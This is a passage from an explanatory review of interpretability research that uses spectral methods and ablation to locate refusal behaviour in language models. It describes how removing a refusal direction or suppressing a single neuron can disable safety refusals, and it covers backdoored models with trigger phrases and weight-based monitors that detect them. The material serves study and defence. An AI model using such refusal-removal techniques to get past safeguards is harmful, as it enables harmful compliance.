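# Spectral methods for locating safety behaviour in instruction-tuned language models: the evidence from ablation

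## Refusal training, directions and what it would mean to locate a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict text, then to follow instructions and decline some of them, such as a request for help with a fraud. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, ask whether some part of the trained model is responsible for the refusals. Their main tool is ablation, in which they remove one component of the model's internal state and see whether the refusals stop. Spectral methods are one way of choosing that component, taking it from the singular vectors or eigenvectors of a matrix built from either the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text).

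A part of a model can be a layer, a handful of weights or, as in most of this research, a direction in a space of several thousand dimensions. Ablation results that seem to contradict each other sometimes concern different kinds of part.

### How a model learns to refuse

*Large Language Models* (2026) defines instruction tuning as training a model on instructions paired with example answers. Developers usually follow this supervised stage with training on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers and the rankings guide further training. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate model to score them.

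Safety examples can be a small part of this mixture. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses the supervised and preference stages of Olmo 3, an open model, with 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. One dataset filed under safety supplies 10,957 of the supervised examples, compared with 227,579 for tool use. The effect is still large. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the released versions of Olmo 3 on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should decline. The rate of unsafe answers was 39.0% before instruction tuning and 3.0% after the supervised stage. It rose somewhat after preference training and fell to 3.9% after reinforcement learning, so nearly all of the drop came during the supervised stage.

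*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a more elaborate form of refusal training. A model reads the safety policy together with a request, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model discards the unsafe answers. Developers then train on the remaining examples, with the policy removed from the prompt, and a reinforcement-learning stage rewards the model for refusing when it should. This training treats refusal as a yes-or-no decision. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so that a partial answer or a refusal with useful alternatives can also earn a high reward. The chat models in the early ablation work mostly refuse in the older way, with a stock apology.

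### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer applies a linear map to the stream, computes an output from the result, and adds that output back to the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Within a layer, attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's, and a block called the MLP processes each token separately.

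Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so whatever it writes stays there until another layer cancels it. A signal written at layer 12 can still be present at layer 20. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and rotating every matrix that touches it to match, would give a model with identical behaviour. The individual entries of the vector therefore have no special status, which is a good reason to look for directions rather than single entries.

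Researchers have to choose a token position as well as a layer. A chat model receives each request inside a template, which puts a few fixed tokens between the request and the answer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses activations from these tokens, where the model has processed the whole request. The vector at the last template token before the answer determines the answer's first word.

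Researchers often check what the stream contains with a linear probe, a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a threshold. *EmoRSS* (2026) trains one at every layer, at the last position of the prompt, to distinguish requests the model will refuse from those it will answer. The weights of the best probe then serve as a refusal direction. But a probe can succeed using information that the model does not use. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, studied models that take spoken requests. At layer 8 of one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, a single direction separated harmful from benign requests almost perfectly, yet removing it there had about one seventieth of the effect on refusal that the same operation had at layer 16.

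### Directions, projections and the singular value decomposition

A direction is a vector of length one in the space of activations. A subspace is everything that one can reach by adding up multiples of several directions. To project an activation x onto a direction r, multiply the two entry by entry and add up the products, which gives a single number r·x, and then take that many copies of r. Directional ablation subtracts the projection:

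x′ = x − (r·x) r

If x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), then r·x is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. The projection of x onto r is (3, 0), and subtracting it from x leaves (0, 4). The result depends heavily on the direction chosen. If r is instead (0.6, 0.8), which also has length one, then r·x is 5, the projection is all of x, and subtracting it leaves (0, 0). To remove a subspace, one picks perpendicular directions that span it and subtracts the projection of x onto each.

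Arditi and colleagues subtract one direction at every layer and token position so that the model can never represent it. Foo and Lee work mostly on one layer at a time, then rescale the vector to its original length; in the example, (0, 4) would become (0, 5). Steering, the opposite operation, adds a multiple of the direction to the activation.

The simplest way to find a candidate is the mean-difference direction: average the activations on harmful requests, average them on harmless ones, subtract, and scale the result to length one. Spectral methods use more of the data. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix A as a sum

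A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector, which is u₁ for the first term, u₂ for the second, and so on. The u's are mutually perpendicular vectors of length one, and so are the v's. The singular values σ are never negative and are ordered from largest to smallest. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1, and its first term accounts for nine tenths of the sum of its squared entries.

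If the columns of A are activation vectors, the first few u's are candidate directions. A can also come from weights. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of a base model from those of its safety-trained version, decomposed the difference, and took the span of the top k vectors as a candidate "safety subspace". The mean difference is the case where A has one column, and the only singular direction is that column scaled to length one. The decomposition orders its terms by size, but a larger term isn't necessarily more related to refusal.

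### How researchers score a refusal

Every ablation result compares the number of refusals before and after the ablation. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and the harmful compliance rate, which papers often call "attack success rate", is the share that it answers. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can also change the subject or produce nonsense.

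The fastest way to identify refusals is to search for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues count a completion as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses 30 phrases, and counts a response as compliance if it contains none of them, is at least ten characters long and does not open with an error or a block from the provider. This rule takes little computation, which matters with about 215,000 responses to score. However, it misses some refusals and counts some compliant answers as refusals. For example, if "cannot" is on the list, a fully compliant answer that says the value of preparation "cannot be overstated" counts as a refusal.

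The opposite mistake, a false positive, counts a safe response as harmful compliance and makes an ablation look more successful than it is. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a request for an advertisement that would persuade children to eat laundry detergent. The model instead warned parents to keep the packets out of reach and to seek medical help if a child had swallowed any. A phrase matcher scored the warning as harmful compliance because it did not open with a stock refusal phrase.

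Phrase matching can also mistake gibberish and deflection for compliance, and ablation tends to produce both. Davis and colleagues found that phrase matching misclassified every response that people had labelled incoherent, so an intervention that merely breaks the model can look like a complete success. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), an ablation at layer 31 of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT cut formal refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%. Deflections, in which the model redirected the conversation without openly declining, accounted for 15 of those 25 percentage points, and a phrase list could easily count them as compliance.

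Some studies instead use a model to classify the content of the response. Arditi and colleagues paired their phrase list with Llama Guard 2, which Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Others use a general-purpose language model to judge whether the response fulfils the request. Such judges can wrongly count a response as compliant because it shares a topic with the request. When asked about mining cryptocurrency on other people's hacked devices, one model gave advice on investigating a compromised wallet, and the judge counted that as compliance. Davis and colleagues also found that the measured success of one attack ranged from 6% to 88% depending on which of three small models was the judge. The judging model was also used in the attack itself, so scoring errors may not explain the whole range.

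Their figures for models with an ablated refusal direction are more directly relevant. On a Qwen model, the harmful compliance rate was 88% by phrase matching and 12% by a language-model judge. The gaps were smaller for two other models, at 98% by phrase matching against 72% by the judge, and 94% against 72%. The Qwen model's true rate is probably between 12% and 88%, because phrase matching counts nonsense and deflection as compliance, while the same kind of judge had a mean error of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 when scoring answers that did fulfil the request.

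The last method generates no text. Refusals tend to open with the same few tokens, so Arditi and colleagues add up the probabilities of those tokens at the start of the answer and take the log-odds. A total probability of 0.9 gives log(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, and 0.1 gives −2.2. Foo and Lee compare refusal openers with compliance openers such as "Sure" and "Here", and checked the resulting scores against labels based on the full text. The scores and labels agreed on 81% of 180 outputs, but on only 70% of the outputs from the ablated model, where the scores were close to zero. In four models, ablation moved the score by similar amounts, between 5.6 and 7.7, but it turned 75% of the refusals into harmful answers in one model, 49% and 10% in two others, and none in the last. A token score is useful for screening many candidate directions, but without the generated text it is weak evidence for a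 claim about behaviour.

None of these methods copes well with models trained to give partial, safe answers, since "refused" and "complied" no longer cover the cases.

### Five senses of "localised"

Refusal could occupy only a few dimensions. In the field's best-known result, Arditi and colleagues report that one direction controls refusal in each of 13 chat models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports an exception in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Removing a direction taken from the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers. Removing a direction averaged over the written reasoning eliminated 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent.

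A behaviour could depend on only a few layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee found that the effect of removing a layer's own direction begins at about layer 14, peaks at layer 17 and is still at half strength at layer 26 of 28, so it spans a band of layers. *Tripwire* (2026) selected the 2,500 neurons most associated with safety in each of three models and found most of them in the middle and upper layers, around layers 12 to 16 in two Llama models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that the attention heads contributing most to a shared refusal direction were in the last fifth of the layers in Llama and Qwen models, but scattered over early and middle depths in Gemma. Even within the Llama family, then, the location depends on whether one counts neurons or attention heads.

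Refusal could depend on only a few weights. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, report that in seven models, suppressing one neuron can be enough to stop refusal. This is a claim about where refusal can fail, and many other weights may still help produce it.

Locating a behaviour can also mean finding the same place whichever dataset is used for the search. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, using methods that select "safety regions" among a model's weights, neurons or layers. They ran each method on ten sets of harmful requests, then divided the number of items shared by all ten regions by the number that appeared in any of them. Identical regions would score 1. Methods that select individual weights or neurons scored between 0.28 and 0.72, and the team could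 not reproduce the one method that selects layers. They interpret the scores as a failure to find a stable region. That seems right, but the regions do share a common core, since ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common. When the team excluded weights that also matter for ordinary requests, the scores fell to between 0.14 and 0.37, so much of this core serves general purposes.

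That drop is relevant to the remaining sense of locating a behaviour, which is whether one can remove refusal without harming general ability. Li and colleagues call this property "locality", a confusing name because even a tiny region could serve many other functions. If removing refusal does harm general ability, safety and ability are entangled. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the two are entangled, based on experiments on the weights and activations of five models.

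A toy model shows that a behaviour can be located in one of these senses but not in another. The model has twelve layers and a residual stream with two entries. When a request is harmful, six of the layers each add (1, 0) to the stream, bringing the first entry to 6, and the model refuses if that entry ends up above 3. Switching off any one or two of the six layers leaves the entry at 5 or 4, so the model still refuses. Removing the direction (1, 0) from the final vector reduces the entry to 0, and the model answers. Refusal here is one-dimensional but distributed over six layers. If the first entry also tracked minus signs in arithmetic, refusal would still be one-dimensional, but removing the direction would also damage the model's arithmetic.

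In a different design, the stream has many entries and a single layer writes along a different direction for each kind of harm, such as fraud or weapons. Refusal is then located in one layer but distributed over many dimensions. Two researchers, one searching with fraud requests and the other with weapons requests, would identify the same layer but report different directions.

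## What a spectrum ranks and why the largest component may not matter

The spectrum of a matrix is the list of its singular values or eigenvalues, from largest to smallest. Spectral methods usually start with the largest values, so their results depend on what the values measure. A large value can mean that activations vary a lot along a direction, that training changed the weights a lot along it, or that a small change along it has a large effect on the output. A direction can have a large value in any of these senses without refusal depending on it.

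### Four kinds of matrix

To build an activation matrix, researchers run N prompts through a model and stack the resulting residual-stream vectors, one row per prompt. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) takes each vector from the position at which the model predicts the first token of its answer. If researchers subtract the average row from every row before computing the singular value decomposition, the squared singular values divided by N are the variances of the activations along the singular directions. This is principal component analysis (PCA), and the directions are the principal components. Without the subtraction, the first singular vector often points towards the average activation, which all the prompts share.

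In a difference matrix, each row is one activation minus another. The two activations might come from a harmful and a harmless request on the same subject, or from the same prompt in a model before and after safety training. A large singular value means many differences are large and lie along the same line. Subtracting the average row can be a mistake here, because it removes any shift common to all the pairs.

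For an input a, the weight change ΔW from base to tuned model alters a layer's output by

ΔW a = σ₁(v₁·a) u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a) u₂ + …

Each singular value σᵢ is the size of the output change for an input of length one along vᵢ, but real inputs may have only a small component in that direction. If σ₁ is 10 and typical inputs have a component of 0.01 along v₁, the output changes by 0.1 along u₁. If σ₁₂ is 2 and inputs have a component of 1 along v₁₂, the output changes by 2 along u₁₂, twenty times as much. Some methods, such as ActSVD, account for this by decomposing a layer's outputs on real prompts.

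The remaining kind of matrix measures how sensitive a loss is to changes in the activation. The loss is a number that is low when the model produces the desired output. Researchers either stack the gradients of the loss (its slopes with respect to the activation), one row per prompt, or compute a matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly those slopes change.

| Matrix | What a large value means | What else could cause it |
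|---|---|---|
| Activations, minus their average | Prompts differ a lot along this direction | Topic, language or length |
| Differences between activations | Two conditions differ in the same way on many prompts | Differences in wording between the two sets |
| Weight change from base to tuned model | Training strongly changed the response to one input direction | Formatting, tone or new skills |
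| Gradients or curvature | A small push has a big effect on the loss | Pushes that simply break the text |

### An example with topic and refusal

Suppose the residual stream has two entries. The first is 3 for requests about chemistry and −3 for requests about cooking, so its variance is 9. The second is 0.5 for harmful requests and −0.5 for harmless ones, so its variance is 0.25. Half of the requests on each topic are harmful, which makes the two features independent. The model refuses whenever the second entry is above 0.

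The covariance matrix has 9 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its top principal component is (1, 0), the topic direction, which accounts for 97% of the variance. Removing this component changes a harmful chemistry request from (3, 0.5) to (0, 0.5), but the model still refuses it, and its decisions on all other requests also stay the same.

Harmful requests average (0, 0.5) and harmless ones (0, −0.5), so the mean-difference direction is (0, 1), which accounts for only 3% of the variance. Removing this direction moves a harmful request at (3, 0.5) to (3, 0), and the model answers it. PCA correctly ranks topic first because the prompts differ most by topic, but it doesn't use the labels that mark which requests are harmful.

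A decomposition can also find refusal if the matrix encodes which requests are harmful. If each row is a harmful request minus a harmless one on the same topic, every row is (0, 1), and so is the first singular direction.

Comparing means can also mislead when the features are no longer independent. If two thirds of the harmful requests are about chemistry, but only one third of the harmless ones are, the means become (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). Their difference points along (2, 1), mostly towards topic. Removing that direction turns a harmful chemistry request into (0.4, −0.8), which the model answers, and a harmless cooking request into (−0.4, 0.8), which it refuses. The harmful compliance rate rises from 0 to 67%, which looks like a partial success, but the model now answers all chemistry requests and refuses all cooking ones. Matching the two sets of prompts by topic avoids this.

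Researchers sometimes summarise a spectrum by its stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. In the original example this is 9.25/9, or about 1.03, so the activations are close to one-dimensional, and that dimension is topic. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* links more varied refusal wording in training to a higher stable rank.

### Which values exceed noise

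Even a matrix of pure noise has a largest singular value, and it can be surprisingly large. Suppose an activation matrix has N rows and d columns, and its entries are independent random numbers with variance s². According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, when N and d are large and c = d/N, the non-zero eigenvalues of the covariance matrix lie between

s²(1 − √c)² and s²(1 + √c)²

With 4,096 dimensions, 1,024 prompts and s² = 1, c is 4 and the nonzero eigenvalues range from 1 to 9. The top component appears to have a variance of 9, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. With 409,600 prompts, the range shrinks to between 0.81 and 1.21.

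*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the eigenvalues of activations with this range and treats those outside it as a sign of task-relevant structure. It models activations as noise plus a few signal directions, each adding variance θ. A standard result for this model is that a signal rises above the noise range only if θ is greater than s²√c. With 1,024 prompts that threshold is 2, so the spectrum would show a topic signal with θ = 9 but not a refusal signal with θ = 0.25. Detecting the refusal signal from the spectrum alone would take more than 65,536 prompts.

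A direction that matters can fall within the range expected from noise. A direction above that range shows only that the activations aren't independent noise, so it may not be relevant to the task. Topic, language and punctuation can all produce such a direction, and calling it "task-relevant" seems too strong unless someone has tested it on the task.

The law also applies to weights, which are random numbers before training. For a matrix with m rows, n columns and entries of standard deviation s, the singular values initially lie between s√n(1 − √(m/n)) and s√n(1 + √(m/n)). *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) took departures from this pattern as strong evidence of learned structure. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) argued that a large fraction of the weights stays random after training and that a relatively small number of large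 singular values encode what the network has learned.

Language models only partly fit that picture. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) applied the law to BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. In all three, the query matrices, which help determine what each token attends to, departed from the random pattern much more than the attention-output matrices did. They then compared the weights' singular vectors with the principal components of the activations entering the same layer. The two tended to line up where the singular values fell outside the noise range, including some unusually small values as well as large ones.

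Staats and colleagues removed singular values from Pythia a tenth at a time to see whether the small ones mattered. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage to text prediction, but in two of the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. They also fine-tuned BERT on a set of yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning left the final accuracy about the same, while removing it afterwards sharply reduced accuracy.

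They suggest that safety training may also depend on small singular values, in which case compressing a model could erase its effects. The BERT result makes this plausible, but it concerns question answering in a small, older model, and they didn't test refusal. The result is at least a good reason not to discard small singular values as noise.

### What post-training does to singular values

*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2026) examines how much tuning changes a model's existing spectrum. It compares Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with its instruction-tuned version and with a DeepSeek model derived from the same base and trained on long written reasoning from a larger model.

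They found that tuning multiplied most singular values by nearly the same factor α in every layer. The main exception was the attention-output matrices of the reasoning model, which had larger factors. Tuning also turned the left and right singular vectors by nearly the same rotation Q. If the base matrix is UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, the tuned matrix is approximately

(UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ

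To test the scaling, He and Cao replaced the instruction-tuned model's singular values with rescaled ones from the base model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, went from 85.1% to 85.6%, but accuracy on the harder MATH-500 fell from 65.5% to 61.7%. When they used singular values from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the same architecture but different pretraining data, accuracy was zero on all four benchmarks.

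They tested the rotation on the attention matrices. Restoring the base model's singular vectors on one side only, so that the two sides no longer matched, reduced accuracy to zero. Applying the matching rotation to that side brought GSM8K accuracy back to 84.5%.

He and Cao conclude that the rotations encode the core of what post-training teaches, while the scaling mostly adjusts how concentrated the model's attention and output probabilities are. Swapping the singular values supports the claim about scaling fairly well, but the rotation test is less convincing, because mismatching the input and output directions would ruin almost any matrix. SVD also leaves the sign of each pair of singular vectors arbitrary, so mixing vectors from two decompositions can scramble a matrix for that reason alone. The benchmarks cover maths and general knowledge, so the experiments don't show whether refusal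 training follows the same pattern.

Still, if a tuned model's singular values are nearly a rescaled copy of the base model's, their sizes won't show which directions the tuning added. This is a good reason to decompose the weight change instead.

### Monitoring a model through its weight change

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the weight change to detect behaviours that fine-tuning has introduced. Many of their test models have a backdoor, a trigger phrase planted in training that makes the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The method does not require knowing the phrase. In each layer, they decompose the change in each of the two matrices that write to the residual stream and keep the top 20 output directions from each. They record how closely activations align with each direction during ordinary chats, and flag any text whose alignment falls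 outside the range seen so far.

They also tested models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget a subject. All the backdoored models were versions of Llama 2 7B.

| Fine-tuned model | Completions flagged | False positives in ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, low-rank fine-tuning, four trigger types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor, low-rank fine-tuning, any one of several triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% |
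| Backdoor, full fine-tuning, two trigger types | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning, any one of several triggers | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Backdoor planted through human-feedback training | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Unlearning of harmful content ("circuit breaker") | 95.4% | 0.90% |

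These are strong results for a method that needs no examples of the behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 66.7% to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary chats. That may be partly right, but when they retrained the model with rarer trigger words, the share of completions flagged rose only to 69.7%. The share of prompts flagged before the model had answered rose more, from 27% to 53%.

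Subtracting the base model was important. On the five models with backdoors from human-feedback training, decomposing the tuned weights alone flagged 100% of completions for two models but only 7%, 43% and 45% for the other three. False-positive rates were about 10%, so the 7% result is no better than flagging texts at random.

The method works partly because it monitors many directions at once. In one of these five models, the 12th singular vector of a matrix in layer 4 cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. Someone who had kept only the first singular vector of each matrix would have missed it.

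Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the method to ordinary instruction-tuned models, where few of the top directions appear to concern safety. They had a language model describe the texts that aligned most and least with each direction. The word "refusal" appeared in 1.6% of the descriptions for OLMo 7B, 5.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 5.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, whereas "multilingual" appeared in 47% to 67%. These descriptions are rough, and a direction may have several functions, but they suggest that a researcher looking for refusal in the weight change would have to examine many unrelated directions.

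Detecting a behaviour is also easier than changing it. For the Harry Potter model, the method flagged 91% of completions on the forgotten subject. Zhong and Raghunathan then subtracted the flagged directions from the activations to try to recover the original knowledge, but this undid little of the unlearning. In their example, the model stopped inventing a "Harry Huggins" story and mentioned Harry Potter, but named R. L. Stine as the author.

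### Directions to which the model is most sensitive

Sensitivity concerns the model's output, so it might seem a better guide than variance or weight change. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied it for steering with a vector v. Their loss is low when the model gives a high probability to a chosen first token, such as the "I" of "I can't help with that". The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to v.

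The Hessian's eigenvalues measure the curvature of the loss. If v moves a small distance s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, curvature changes the loss by ½λs². For s = 0.1, this change is 1 if λ is 200 and 0.01 if λ is 2. Azizi and colleagues call the directions whose eigenvalues have the largest absolute values "sharp".

They started with an ordinary steering vector, the mean difference between activations on 20 pairs of contrasting examples, and subtracted its components along the 15 sharpest directions. The subtracted part was only about 1–5% of the vector's squared length. They then tested the vector with and without those components on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

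Steering was meant to make the models refuse more harmful requests. Qwen refused 78% of them without steering. The ordinary vector reduced this to 36–44%, depending on the layer, while the corrected vector raised it to 88–98%. At layer 10, the refusal rate was 44% with the ordinary vector and 98% with the corrected one, and subtracting only the sharpest direction was enough to reach 90%. Llama refused 62% without steering, 24–52% with the ordinary vector and 74–76% with the corrected one.

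The other experiments suggest that the sharp directions mainly disrupt the model rather than specifically oppose refusal. Steering towards refusal with the sharp part alone, at high strength, produced mostly incoherent text. In a separate test on harmless requests that look dangerous, this steering made Qwen and Llama refuse at least 95% of the time. Reversing the sign should have weakened refusal, but Llama then refused every harmful request, often by repeating the same sentence.

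Azizi and colleagues report that the sharp part "reverses" behaviour in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer, because the unwanted token was more likely than the wanted one on 53–100% of inputs. But random directions gave 60–86% in most conditions, so only the upper part of the 53–100% range is good evidence that the sharp part has a special effect. The refusal rates come from 50 completions each, scored mainly by phrase matching. On Mistral, phrase matching counted 12% of unsteered completions as refusals, while a language-model judge counted 52%. In another comparison, on Qwen at layer 10, the refusal rate was 92% with ordinary steering and 100% with the corrected vector, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the set-up.

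The experiment also changes only the vector that the researchers add. It leaves the model's own activations intact, so it doesn't show whether normal refusals depend on the sharp directions.

The study does show how much the choice of matrix matters. In Qwen at layer 21, it compared the 15 sharpest directions for a sentiment task with the top 15 principal components of activations on general text. The two subspaces overlapped about as little as two random ones, with an average cosine of 0.077 between them. A direction near the top of one spectrum can therefore be far from the top of another. A spectrum is useful for choosing which of several thousand directions to test first, but researchers need ablation to find out whether refusal depends on any of them.

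## What removing a direction can show about necessity

Researchers who ablate a direction usually want to show that a behaviour depends on some piece of information, such as whether a request is harmful. Their argument has three premises: the ablation removed the information, it removed nothing else that matters, and the behaviour changed. They conclude that the behaviour depends on the information. Some also infer from unchanged behaviour that the model did not need the information.

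Scoring the model's responses is mostly enough to check whether the behaviour changed. The other two premises are harder to check, and either can be false even when the refusal rate drops from 100% to zero.

### Whether the information is gone

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which an activation holds the same label twice, as h = (y, y), where y is 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. A probe that reads only the first entry classifies every request correctly, and its direction is (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new probe that reads the second entry is always right. The model's behaviour collapses if the rest of the model uses the first entry, and stays the same if it uses the second. The activation still contains the label in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs the label.

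Removing the mean-difference direction works better. The two classes average (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the direction is r = (1, 1)/√2. For h = (y, y), r·h = √2 y, and subtracting (r·h)r from h leaves (0, 0). Removing any other single direction leaves a nonzero multiple of y in at least one entry.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this result in *LEACE*. For a set of activations with class labels, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average activation is the same in every class. The cross-entropy loss commonly used to train probes is convex.

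A linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class's average activation, so if the classes share an average activation, the predictor's average output is the same for all of them. Under a convex loss, spreading the outputs around that average can't reduce the expected loss, so the predictor can't do better than the best constant. Conversely, if the averages differ, some predictor with a small weight along the difference has a lower cross-entropy loss than any constant.

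With two classes, the averages differ only along the mean-difference direction, so removing it makes them equal. This is guaranteed only for the activations used to compute the averages. The averages may differ along another direction at another layer or token position, or for a kind of harmful request missing from the original set. Arditi and colleagues take a direction from one layer and position and remove it at every layer and position, which goes well beyond this guarantee.

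Ablation at one layer also changes the inputs to later layers, so Belrose and colleagues fit their erasers in sequence, computing each one on activations that the earlier erasers have already altered. Erasers fitted separately on the intact model may fail when applied together.

Scores on a direction can still distinguish harmful from harmless requests when the two groups have the same average. For example, if all harmless requests score 0, three quarters of harmful requests score 1 and the rest score −3, both averages are 0, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies 87.5% of a balanced set correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) raises this problem for AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 0.75 in this example.

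### The refit check on small networks

A refit check tests the removal directly. After the ablation, researchers train a new probe to see whether it can still recover the information. Jiang ran this check on networks trained for three formal tasks. In the parity task, the network tracks whether the number of 1s so far in a string is odd or even. In permutation composition, it tracks the combined result of successive reorderings of three objects. In bracket depth, it tracks how many brackets are open, up to ten.

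Jiang trained five kinds of network on each task: a transformer and four designs that update a running state (Mamba, Mamba-2, LSTM and GRU). Each network had four layers, 128 entries in the residual stream and fewer than a million parameters. Jiang trained each combination of design and task four times, which produced 60 networks.

After Jiang removed the original probe's direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original's accuracy in 58 of the 60 networks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two exceptions were Mamba networks trained on parity, and only one showed a substantial fall. New probes also regained accuracy when Jiang removed every direction the original probe used, which can be up to ten for the eleven possible bracket depths.

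Removing a single direction nevertheless reduced the networks' own accuracy by close to a third on bracket depth, but by only 0–4.9% on parity and permutations. These figures do not show that the networks need information about bracket depth or that they hardly need information about parity, because the information survived in nearly every case. The small losses may also depend on the details of the test, since an appendix gives losses of 19% and 32% for Mamba and transformer networks on parity.

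To remove more of the information, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). This method trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats until no probe performs better than chance. Jiang stopped at 100 directions if probes still performed better than chance. Removing so many directions can damage a network regardless of what they encode, so Jiang compared each result with the effect of removing a matched random subspace.

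On parity and permutation tasks, removing the directions together eliminated 78–98% of above-chance accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing random subspaces of the same dimension eliminated at most 3.9%, so the directions that looked almost irrelevant one at a time were important together.

The bracket-depth results need more care. Every run reached the limit of 100 directions, which is most of a 128-entry stream, and random subspaces of that size were destructive too. The comparison at 32 directions is fairer:

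| Network trained on bracket depth | Loss, 32 probe directions | Loss, 32 random directions | Loss, 100 probe directions | Loss, 100 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 83% | 4% | 93% | 59% |
| Mamba | 56% | 3% | 70% | 31% |
| Mamba-2 | 67% | 1% | 85% | 35% |
| LSTM | 57% | 28% | 86% | 63% |
| GRU | 73% | 14% | 90% | 64% |

The first three comparisons at 32 directions are convincing, while those for the LSTM and GRU are weaker.

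The erasure was often incomplete, however. In 12 of the 15 combinations, at least some runs reached the limit before the probes fell to chance. After Jiang had removed 100 directions from the LSTMs, new probes could still decode parity with 86% accuracy, although the networks had lost 97% of their above-chance accuracy. By Jiang's reasoning, this shows that the LSTMs depend on the removed directions, but it doesn't cleanly test whether they need parity information at that layer. The best evidence comes from the Mamba-2 networks on parity and permutations, where probes fell almost to chance and the networks lost 97–98% of their above-chance accuracy, compared with 0–2% for random subspaces.

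One Mamba network trained on parity gave the opposite result. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe was right only 51% of the time, but the network's accuracy did not fall. This is good evidence against necessity because the behaviour survived even though the information was no longer linearly readable at that layer.

Jiang repeated the test on two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on the tasks. Removing up to 256 of their 768 directions reduced performance on parity by 71% and 89%, while removing random subspaces reduced it by 2.4% and 1.3%. On bracket depth, Pythia's performance fell by 92%, but removing a random subspace also reduced it by 42%. Only 4 of the 16 erasures brought performance down to chance, so the information is probably more redundant in wider models.

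In these small models on formal tasks, removing a probe's direction can leave its target almost unchanged. The results don't establish how often this happens with refusal in chat models, which are many times larger.

Jiang also describes two ways a direction can be a poor test even before the refit. First, the probe and the ablation may act on different vectors. Standard software returns Pythia's last-layer activations after a final normalisation, while an ablation usually acts before it. Second, a probe's direction may account for very little of the activations' variation. In Mamba-130M on parity, it accounted for no more than a random direction, so the 0.02% loss from removing it is almost no evidence about whether the direction is necessary.

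### A refit check on refusal

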